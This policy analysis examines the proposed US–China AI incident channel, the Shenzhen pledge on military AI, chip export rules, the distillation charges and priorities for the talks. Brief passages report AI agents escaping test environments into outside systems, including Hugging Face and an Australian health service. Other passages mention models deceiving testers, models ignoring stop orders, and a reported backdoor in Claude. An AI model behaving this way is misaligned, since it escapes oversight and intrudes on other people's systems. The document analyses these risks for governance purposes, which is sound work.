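Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue four days later, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models and exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command. He warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI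 cooperation and competition* (2026).

In the speech, Bessent explained the channel's purpose a little more clearly than the September texts had. According to EconoTimes, he said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving *its* models. This suggests that a government would mainly use the channel to report its own accidents. It might not use it to complain about an attack by the other side, as the Americans did in their message to Moscow in October 2016. But only Bessent has described the channel this way, and neither September text contains the restriction.

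Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and said AI should always remain under human control. Neither that article nor the other press accounts give any new detail about the incident channel. The Chinese account of the meeting left out AI chips, and the White House had not yet published its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

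### The military pledge

The most striking outcome claimed for Shenzhen is the pledge on human control of military AI. Bessent reported it on CNBC the next day, but VOA noted that it appears in no written statement.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three different ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

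These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack, and a drone in the attack then picks its own target. That choice would break the rule on "any military decisions", because no human took part in it. It would not break the rule on launching operations, because a human launched this one. Whether it broke the remaining rule would depend on what counts as a major action. With a published text, officers and lawyers would at least know which rule to interpret.

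Xi's published remarks are consistent with Bessent's account but are not independent evidence for it. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should stay under human control, but he had said much the same at the White House in September, and neither remark was specifically about weapons. Bessent could well be right about what the two men said to each other, since he had just returned from the trip and it would be odd to invent a promise that Beijing could deny. But he also called the pledge one of the trip's major achievements, so he had a reason to describe it generously.

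The Shenzhen pledge covers much more military activity than the Lima statement but is much less well documented. Both governments put the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons in writing, but Bessent and his successors will have no common text to consult on exactly what Trump and Xi agreed in 2026.

Bessent also does not command the officers who would have to carry out such a pledge, and they meet in separate channels. In September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and defence officials discussed this in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) relayed a report that differing views within the American government had slowed a military memorandum on preventing accidents,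 which was still unfinished. The two militaries have been discussing accidents at sea since 1998, so they would probably need much longer to agree on what human involvement means for AI.

### The session planned for November

A working session was expected to follow the Shenzhen summit, and UDN reported that both sides had formally confirmed it for 27 November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue on 24 November as due that month. Abiri wanted the two governments' next topic to be what developers must do before releasing a system.

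As of early December, there is no known public report that the session took place. The officials may have met without publicity or postponed the meeting. They may also have decided that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was enough, which the White House's wording would allow. The exact date is also uncertain because it comes from a single news report.

Other bodies from the same summits have a clearer public record. The Board of Trade, which the leaders created in May to arrange tariff cuts, first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its agriculture group met in Beijing ten days later. China's commerce ministry announced the board's first meeting and commented publicly on the agriculture talks. If the AI session did take place, the governments may have kept quiet about it because the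 subject was more sensitive or because they had nothing to announce.

Trump and Xi were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They already had to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. As of early December, the two governments could still use the meeting to publish terms for the incident channel or put the military pledge in writing.

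### What the governments have not specified

For the moment the channel is an agreement to have a channel. Several basic points are still open:

- Neither government has named its contact point or said whether anyone will be on duty at night. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the work would need dedicated technical staff, who might sit in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).
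- They have not defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.
- They have not said that a recipient must reply, or even confirm that it has received a message. There is no published deadline for a first warning or a later update.
- They have not said what information a warning must contain, or how the recipient must protect it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a tense period would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.
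- They have not said how a government would learn of an accident inside a private company in time to pass it on. Triolo argues that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home.

The missing definition is the most awkward gap because the suggested ones would produce different results. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent entering computers in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an OpenAI model had entered a Chinese health-statistics service, as one did in Australia, and had done no damage, Washington would have to send a warning under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. Under the American proposal from New York, officials would first have to decide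 whether a quiet intrusion into health data threatened China's national security.

Yuyuan Tantian's suggestions for the November session are close to this list. It proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and on rules for which events to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen when a government fails to report one. This last proposal goes further than anything in the published texts and is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's warning, since a penalty for not reporting is a step from exchanging views towards enforcing rules. The commentary is not an official Chinese position, but Yuyuan Tantian's contact with the negotiating side makes it a better guide to Beijing's thinking than most commentary.

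Officials have filled such gaps quickly before. The 2015 cybercrime dialogue started with similarly general promises, and a year later it had guidelines for requests and a working hotline. But the US–Russian working group on cyber threats met only once, and its channel never got a public deadline for replies. The AI dialogue has also held only one session on the public record.

### A channel run by trade officials

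Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and his Chinese counterpart on trade is He. Having them handle AI has advantages because they have direct access to their presidents and meet or speak often, as both countries need the trade talks. The September session took place during the eighth round of those talks. The Geneva delegations had no regular schedule of meetings, which may be one reason they never met again.

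The choice also fixes part of the mismatch at Geneva, where a technology official faced a diplomat responsible for the whole relationship. The two delegations' leaders now have similar jobs, but neither man is an expert on AI, and neither normally leads people who test models. The American government's testers work for the Commerce Department, which set up the federal office that evaluates advanced models. Bessent can ask for its experts, but they work for a colleague he has been quarrelling with, and he publicly criticised the department in November over its handling of chip exports.

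The bigger problem is that the AI talks are tied to the dispute over chip exports. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said in May that separate meetings on subjects such as chip exports might create a better atmosphere for the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted to keep chips out of them. The governments have instead given both subjects to the same people. On 16 November, three days before Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. When Bessent next offers to compare testing methods with Chinese officials, he will do so as head of a department that has just helped limit the chips Chinese companies can use to build models.

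So far the dispute has not visibly damaged the AI talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule, but the leaders met as planned and Xi still spoke in favour of coordination on AI safety. This is only one case, and both leaders wanted a friendly summit at the time. A better test would come if the trade truce lapsed in January 2027 and either side stopped attending the consultations. The commerce ministry has made the AI dialogue part of those consultations, so a boycott over tariffs would presumably stop the AI sessions too.

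The incident channel could avoid the same outcome if the governments give it a separate office. The nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow kept exchanging messages after most other contact had ended, partly because they were run by duty staff who could work without a meeting of ministers. Trade negotiators don't normally staff an office overnight, and they would have to find out from technical agencies what had happened before they could send a useful warning. The commerce ministry also describes He and Bessent personally as the dialogue's founders, so if either man lost his job, the other government would need to know whom to contact.

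## What stands in the way of official contact on AI

The officials who run the US–China AI dialogue also negotiate over trade, so a new limit on chip exports can disrupt the AI talks. The two governments also have no matching offices for AI safety, fear giving away secrets, and use the same safety terms to mean different things. Officials could solve some of these problems with a glossary or a duty rota, but others depend on what Trump and Xi want.

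### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would loosen its limits on chip sales, and China would accept safety rules or inspections in return. Neither government is known to have proposed this, but chips came up as soon as officials met in Geneva in 2024. Four attendees said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

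The bargain would give Beijing something it has asked for, but the United States could not take the chips back if China later ignored the safety rules, and Chinese developers could use them to build more dangerous models. If China earned chips with each safety measure, it would also have a reason to hold back further measures for later negotiations. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a commentary in The Korea Times, opposes any package deal and argues that each side should instead learn what the other fears about AI and how it is addressing those fears.

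China may also want American chips less than it did in 2024. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). But American restrictions cause some of that fall, so it is a poor measure of demand. Chinese companies have also been renting Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests they still want them.

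In September 2026 the two governments agreed on the AI dialogue without a public deal on chips. Greer said his side had taken export controls on national security grounds "off the table". Neither government mentioned the controls in its account of the summit. Kyle Chan found this strange, because Xi had regularly raised them with Joe Biden. Beijing evidently does not always demand a concession on chips before talking about AI.

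### The chip rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department released a new rule on advanced chips on 16 November. It took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Earlier controls dealt mainly with shipments of chips, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants to rent 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a company from Shanghai. The new rule works like this:

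- A supplier needs an American licence to send advanced chips to the data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies generally need far more than that to train a frontier model.
- Splitting the order between linked data centres or renting through a middleman makes no difference. If the chips are already in Malaysia and the owner later takes on such a customer, the owner needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
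- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly.

China's commerce ministry said that the US rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. It threatened countermeasures and, in the same statement, asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

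Beijing had reacted in much the same way in October, when the United States ordered its civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. The ministry called this an abuse of national security but hoped Washington would "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It described the order as a ban on Chinese companies' AI in general, but the law firm Steptoe notes in *Sanctions Update* (2026) that the order applies only to DeepSeek.

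China protested twice in a month but did not publicly withdraw from the AI talks. However, there is no public record that the AI session expected in November took place. If it did not, the rule could be the reason, but nothing published shows that it was.

### The distillation charges

Distillation means training one AI model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

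In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means using those models' outputs to train their own. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers to hide where their requests came from.

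The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. Part of their complaint is that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use. They also believe the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. China's commerce ministry says the country's AI progress has nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

These charges complicate any exchange on safety testing, because safety testers, like distillers, have to send a model many questions and record the answers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers think a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, and that people in Washington can easily take this as pressure to hand over technology. The American agencies have also advised developers to subtly alter a model's answers when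 they suspect distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. If a developer mistook a Chinese safety tester for a distiller, the altered answers would invalidate the test.

Officials can avoid most of this problem. A safety test can use far fewer questions than the millions of exchanges in the alleged campaigns, so the two sides could agree on a maximum number of questions. They could also each test their own models and compare only their methods.

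### Offices that do not match

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the American government. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models. But these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release.

CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. That month Trump also signed an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer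 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

China has no equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing institutes. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, has more power than CAISI. It requires security assessments before developers can offer some AI services to the public, but it mainly deals with online content and data. Asia Society finds that no Chinese body both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority over them.

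| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI, plus government nuclear laboratories for nuclear and radiological risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Control over release | Voluntary early access for the government | Security assessments for some public services |
| Cyber threats | NSA and CISA | Ministries of public security and state security |
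| Leading the AI dialogue | Treasury | Vice-premier He Lifeng, through the trade talks |

CAISI's testers would therefore have to deal with either a regulator that does different work or an institute that cannot speak for the government. One of the stronger candidates, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. Asia Society adds that CAISI's staff have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

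Asia Society suggests that this lack of suitable institutions may limit the talks more immediately than mistrust does. That is plausible for joint work on testing, which needs people with similar skills on both sides, but less convincing for incident notification. The American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres belong to different kinds of ministry but still exchanged thousands of messages. Each government had named and staffed an office, and Washington and Beijing could do the same for AI without first reorganising their agencies.

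### The expertise-authority gap

A duty officer who receives a message may still not understand it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about frontier AI risks, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage a crisis. Asia Society had already used the phrase in June 2026, mostly for a similar gap between government agencies.

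A Chinese official who received an American warning that an AI agent had "obtained credentials outside its test environment" would have to decide whether to wake a minister. Engineers could tell him how far such an agent might get, but they work for a company that may worry an honest answer will attract regulators' scrutiny. Even if they explained the risk, they could not promise the Americans that China would hold off on retaliation while it investigated.

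Xiao mentions that an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain it, and using the model required no treaty. Five days after Xiao's article appeared, the American agencies named Z.ai in their distillation advisory. Z.ai's engineers might be useful at a meeting on escaped agents, but American officials would now find it awkward to invite them.

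Governments can narrow this gap by hiring more specialists or bringing company engineers to meetings as advisers. Kimmel suggests starting with a public call for comments, as the US government did before setting up the Board of Trade. Companies would have their own interests in such talks, including learning about foreign competitors. An engineer could answer officials' technical questions without attending the whole meeting.

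### Secrecy, spying and travel

The American order of June 2026 creates a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need special attention. Asia Society explains that a public threshold could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. An American official therefore could not tell a Chinese counterpart exactly what the threshold is, even if they were trying to agree on which incidents to report.

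Prosecutions for theft add to the suspicion. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. A judge then threw out the espionage counts and sentenced him to a year in prison, and prosecutors are appealing the dismissal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The case makes any technical exchange with China harder to defend in Washington, much as the Cox Report did for the nuclear laboratories' exchanges, although Ding took the secrets as an employee and his case is not evidence that official talks leak.

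Chinese institutions have similar fears about American products. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its employees from using the model.

Xiao also says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. She wants them to attend technical discussions without fearing that doing so will make future travel or academic exchanges harder. She does not cite a travel rule or a researcher who got into trouble, so her article is better evidence of the worry than of how often it comes true. She also mentions a growing number of track two dialogues, and Kimmel cites a count of 12 between China and the West, so unofficial contact continues.

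Xiao's proposal to meet online or in third countries makes travel easier but does not protect a researcher who is later accused at home of helping a rival. Before the meeting, governments could give participants written permission that states what they may discuss. The Chinese general who held up the laboratory exchange in the 2000s asked for something similar, but only after the accusations had been made.

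### What "safe and controllable" means

Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Kimmel warns that shared terms like these can mean either protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes the difference easy to miss in translation.

A Chinese model that runs entirely on Chinese chips is more controllable in the sense that Washington cannot cut off its hardware, but it might still ignore an operator's order to stop. American officials also use "security" for both kinds of concern. They removed DeepSeek's products partly because users' data could end up on servers in China, a concern unrelated to whether the model obeys instructions.

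The two countries' lists of technical dangers have become more alike since Geneva. China's cybersecurity standards committee now counts models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments among the dangers, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The committee's guidance does not bind developers, but Chinese delegates would find it harder to dismiss runaway AI as theoretical now that an official body has described it.

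This obstacle is among the easiest for officials to remove. They can leave the word "controllable" to the leaders' speeches and describe events plainly, such as a model that keeps running after an operator tells it to stop.

### Politics in both capitals

In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. The two governments agreed on a dialogue anyway, because Trump wanted one. But a channel that depends on the president can end when that president leaves office. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks that began in Geneva, but found little interest until Mythos appeared.

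The politics became harder in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. Huang had been the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls on China. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) expected the scandal to bring tighter controls but not to end the AI talks. The chip rule came out three days later. Pressure may grow when the new Congress meets in January 2027. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, William Yang of the International Crisis Group said that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter chip controls.

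Outsiders see less of the politics in Beijing. According to Asia Society, several leaders each oversee part of China's AI policy and check one another. He Lifeng handles trade with the United States, but another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology, and the internet regulator answers to a party commission on which Cai Qi sits. The commerce and foreign ministries cannot give orders to the military or the security services. He Lifeng may therefore need his colleagues' agreement, or Xi's, before he can promise that a Chinese agency will report an accident.

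### The critics' case

American critics argue that China has little reason to give anything up, because it can look like a responsible power and delay tougher measures just by attending meetings. Kimmel, who supports the talks, concedes that either government might want to talk without doing anything. Critics also point to China's weak enforcement of earlier promises on trade and hacking, including the 2015 promise on commercial theft. They add that Chinese companies are already copying American models, and that technical meetings could help them more.

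American companies may also have more to lose from an exchange. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year, as the Korea Times commentary reports. If American experts described their methods in detail and Chinese experts replied with general principles, China would learn more than it gave away.

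The fear that talks would delay American measures against China has not come true so far. The United States sanctioned Chinese companies, banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies and restricted foreign data centres within two months of agreeing to the dialogue. The former officials Chow cites would also reply that the United States gains information about Chinese weaknesses.

The broken promises are a stronger objection, but they count more against some agreements than others. A Chinese promise to stop developing a certain kind of model would be very hard to check, whereas American defenders could compare a warning that included times and network addresses with their own records. China could still decline to send a warning, but that would leave the United States no worse informed than it is without a channel. The main danger is that American officials would take silence as proof that nothing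 had happened.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep model weights, training methods and detailed attack techniques out of the talks, but a much weaker reason to refuse to exchange telephone numbers.

### The Chinese case

Chinese critics suspect that the United States uses AI safety to hold back a competitor. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to Chinese state television, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Sullivan acknowledged this suspicion, saying that the Chinese naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap". A limit on both countries' models could also preserve an American lead, so it would hurt China more.

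American officials have supplied some of the best evidence for this view. The distillation advisory describes a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", and CISA's acting director warned that the campaigns could "close the gap" with American companies. Both complaints are about competition rather than accidents or terrorism. The Treasury's part in the chip rule also supports this view.

China has good grounds to believe that Washington wants to slow its AI industry, but that does not mean the incident channel is part of that effort. For the dialogue, the United States has proposed an alert system and a comparison of testing methods, neither of which would limit the size or power of a Chinese model. An alert could also protect a Chinese hospital from an American company's mistake. Beijing would have more reason to worry if the United States began using what it learned in the talks to choose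 targets for sanctions.

### What officials can fix

The two technical teams could agree on definitions, name contact points, limit the number of test questions and give researchers written permission to attend. None of this requires either government to trust the other's motives. Involving companies is harder because officials may need new laws to require every developer to report a serious accident, although they can already invite engineers to a meeting.

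Ministers decide when to announce sanctions. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new ones just before a session. Bessent's department was involved in both the chip rule and the dialogue, so he could have pointed out that the dates clashed. Better timing would spare officials some bad meetings, though it would not change the policy.

Only Trump and Xi can decide how to weigh chip policy against safety, or overrule ministers who want to use the talks as leverage. Separating the incident channel from the trade consultations would also take an order from them.

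## What an AI channel could cover, and in what order

Officials who meet only a few times a year have to choose which dangers from AI to discuss first. Warning the other government when an AI agent has accidentally entered a computer system in its country looks like the best start. Such accidents have already happened, and a government can report one without confessing to an attack or explaining how the agent works. Many proposals start with broader subjects, either cybersecurity or misuse by terrorists and criminals. Rivals can work together on some tasks in both areas, but other tasks would quickly lead to accusations.

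### Starting with cybersecurity

Banks, hospitals and power companies in both countries run much of the same software, so a flaw in a widely used program endangers both. Singer (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades. He expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. A criminal could then use a model from either country against targets in the other.

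Both governments already have computer emergency teams that routinely deal with intrusions. The evidence these teams use, such as network addresses and malware samples, means the same thing in Beijing as in Washington. The two sides planned to exchange this kind of material in December 2016, so officials would not have to invent a procedure.

AI that finds flaws can also help the people who fix them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared policy documents from the two countries and found strong agreement that AI can make other systems safer. In a 2023 order, President Joe Biden told two American departments to try using AI to find and fix serious flaws in software and networks. That same year, the Chinese company Tencent described using AI to spot and predict attacks.

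The main objection is that each government suspects the other of breaking into its networks. American officials discussing the safety of water utilities would be talking to a government they believe has hacked those utilities. On 20 November 2026, just after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The people with the most expertise may also be the least suitable participants, because agencies like the NSA both defend networks and spy on foreign ones.

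A government that reports a flaw gives the other side a chance to use it. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to transfer files. The program's developers need three weeks to write a fix, and many hospitals take months to install it. If Washington told Beijing on the first day, Chinese hospitals could disconnect the program, but Chinese spies would have weeks to use the flaw elsewhere. If Washington waited for the fix, the developers would publish it and Beijing would hardly need a private warning. Governments sometimes keep flaws secret for their own spying, so each side would suspect the other of reporting only the flaws it didn't need.

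Xiao has two suggestions that don't require anyone to reveal a flaw. The governments could agree on protected categories of critical infrastructure and write voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. She puts these ideas under misuse by non-state actors, but criminals would ignore a negative list. It would mainly restrain the governments' own hackers, and an accuser would have to prove who had ordered an intrusion, as with the 2015 promise on trade secrets.

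Cybersecurity is therefore a reasonable first subject if officials stick to accidents and ordinary crime rather than starting with their own governments' operations or unpatched flaws.

### Starting with terrorists and criminals

In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass and Chan's interview before the May summit, Kyle Chan argued that the two countries share an interest in stopping terrorists or criminals who could use AI to attack either one, and that they can work together on this without trusting each other in general. He also warned of "safety arbitrage", in which a user turns to one country's models after the other's refuse to help. To prevent this, he proposed non-binding guidelines on which requests about hacking, chemistry and biology a model should refuse.

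Such guidelines would work best for models that stay on a company's servers. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so users can remove their refusals. For open-weight models, testing before release matters more than a rule about refusals.

Terrorism is politically easier to discuss than hacking because neither government has to accuse the other. Bessent described the "protocol" of May 2026 as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. According to Xiao, the chair's statement at the Shanghai AI conference in July called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries also worry about thieves copying a model's parameters, and suggested that both would want to stop skilled hackers who don't work for any government.

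Describing acts instead of groups would avoid much of the old dispute over who counts as a terrorist, but testers in the two countries have also judged the same act differently. Under Biden's order, the danger depended on how much a model added to what a person could already do with the internet. In its tests, a research institute under China's industry ministry treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

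The two approaches can produce opposite results. A test for forbidden content might fail a model for reciting a chemical fact from a school textbook, though this gives a would-be poisoner nothing new, and might pass a model that avoids every forbidden word but helps him work out why his experiment failed. These comparisons rest on documents from April 2024 or earlier. China's standards committee has since recognised a wider range of dangers, so the gap has probably narrowed.

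Tests of weapons knowledge are also hard to share safely, because a beginner can learn what to study from the questions that separate beginners from capable weapon-makers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warned that a good measure of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to build a system with that ability. Singer would keep specialist knowledge in fields such as biology out of the talks.

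Chan also wants the governments to share limited information about attempted misuse, such as sample prompts, patterns of behaviour and suspected aims. A developer could use these patterns to recognise new attempts without learning who made the earlier ones. Sharing names would be riskier because, as in the Uyghur cases, the sender cannot control how the other government uses them.

A channel that covered only terrorism might be used too little. Serious attempts to make a weapon with AI are presumably rare, and duty officers who hardly ever send a message won't be good at it in an emergency. Also covering AI-enabled fraud, which Xiao includes in the same category, would give them more practice.

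### Kimmel's survey

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people which subjects the US and Chinese governments could keep discussing despite their disputes. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six had taken part in track two work on AI safety. Each rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that an official dialogue could make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some of the topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues' study.

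Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already made a brief public statement, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The track two participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

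When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics came out ahead:

- the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

He recommends a working group on the first three, which would start with exchanges of information that require little from each government and later attempt closer cooperation. He thinks these three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the governments' interests mostly agree.

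These results favour starting with terrorism over cybersecurity, but less strongly than the list suggests. The former officials considered repairing open-source software feasible but did not say the same of biosecurity. A reader who cares more about feasibility than value could reasonably put software repair first.

The survey is also very small. If one of seven people changes a rating from 2 to 5, the group's average rises by about 0.4 points. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and referrals, so they don't represent either profession. All the former officials were American, which makes their ratings a poor guide to what Beijing would accept. The gap between the two groups is still informative. Those who had negotiated with Chinese officials expected less from new talks than those who had met Chinese experts privately. They may know more about how talks fail, or they may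 be too discouraged by talks on other subjects.

### What rivals can share safely

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for agreement between existing Chinese and American documents. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies and companies' reports on their models. Researchers labeled 430 passages by the risk or policy each one discussed, then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

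On risks, the study found strong overlap between the two countries only for unreliable systems and for systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was moderate for dangerous abilities, cybersecurity and the testing of models. The two countries therefore agreed most about ordinary product safety, which governments hardly need a secure line to discuss. The study recommends leaving product safety to standards bodies and using official talks to discuss tests for dangerous abilities, with a subgroup working on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors.

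The American half of this comparison is badly out of date because it relied heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has rescinded. The researchers also settled disagreements over grades by discussion and did not measure how often independent readers would agree. They acknowledge that common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable.

Bucknall and colleagues asked what could go wrong if rivals worked together. They considered four risks:

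- The work could make the most advanced AI everywhere more powerful.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose other national secrets.
- It could give someone an opening for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They compared four kinds of cooperation on these risks. Verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and protocols (written procedures and good practice) seemed easier for rivals than shared infrastructure or joint evaluation of models.

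Protocols did well because the participants mostly write down what they already know, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report and to whom. Evaluation is harder because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. For example, testers and users found that models did better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and developers later built this instruction into some of their products. Testing a model's hacking ability could also require details of a country's own networks.

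An inspector who comes to verify how much computing power a data centre has may also learn how the building is guarded. Bucknall and colleagues reached their judgments by reasoning about each area, not by observing officials at work, and they did not try to measure the benefits. A topic can be safe to discuss and still not be useful enough to justify a meeting. An agreed incident form is both low-risk and useful, because the two governments have already promised a channel that needs one.

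### The main proposals compared

Godek and Elmgren's proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue is the most complete design for an AI channel. Participants would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Godek and Elmgren propose building the dialogue in phases and modelling it on the US–China maritime talks.

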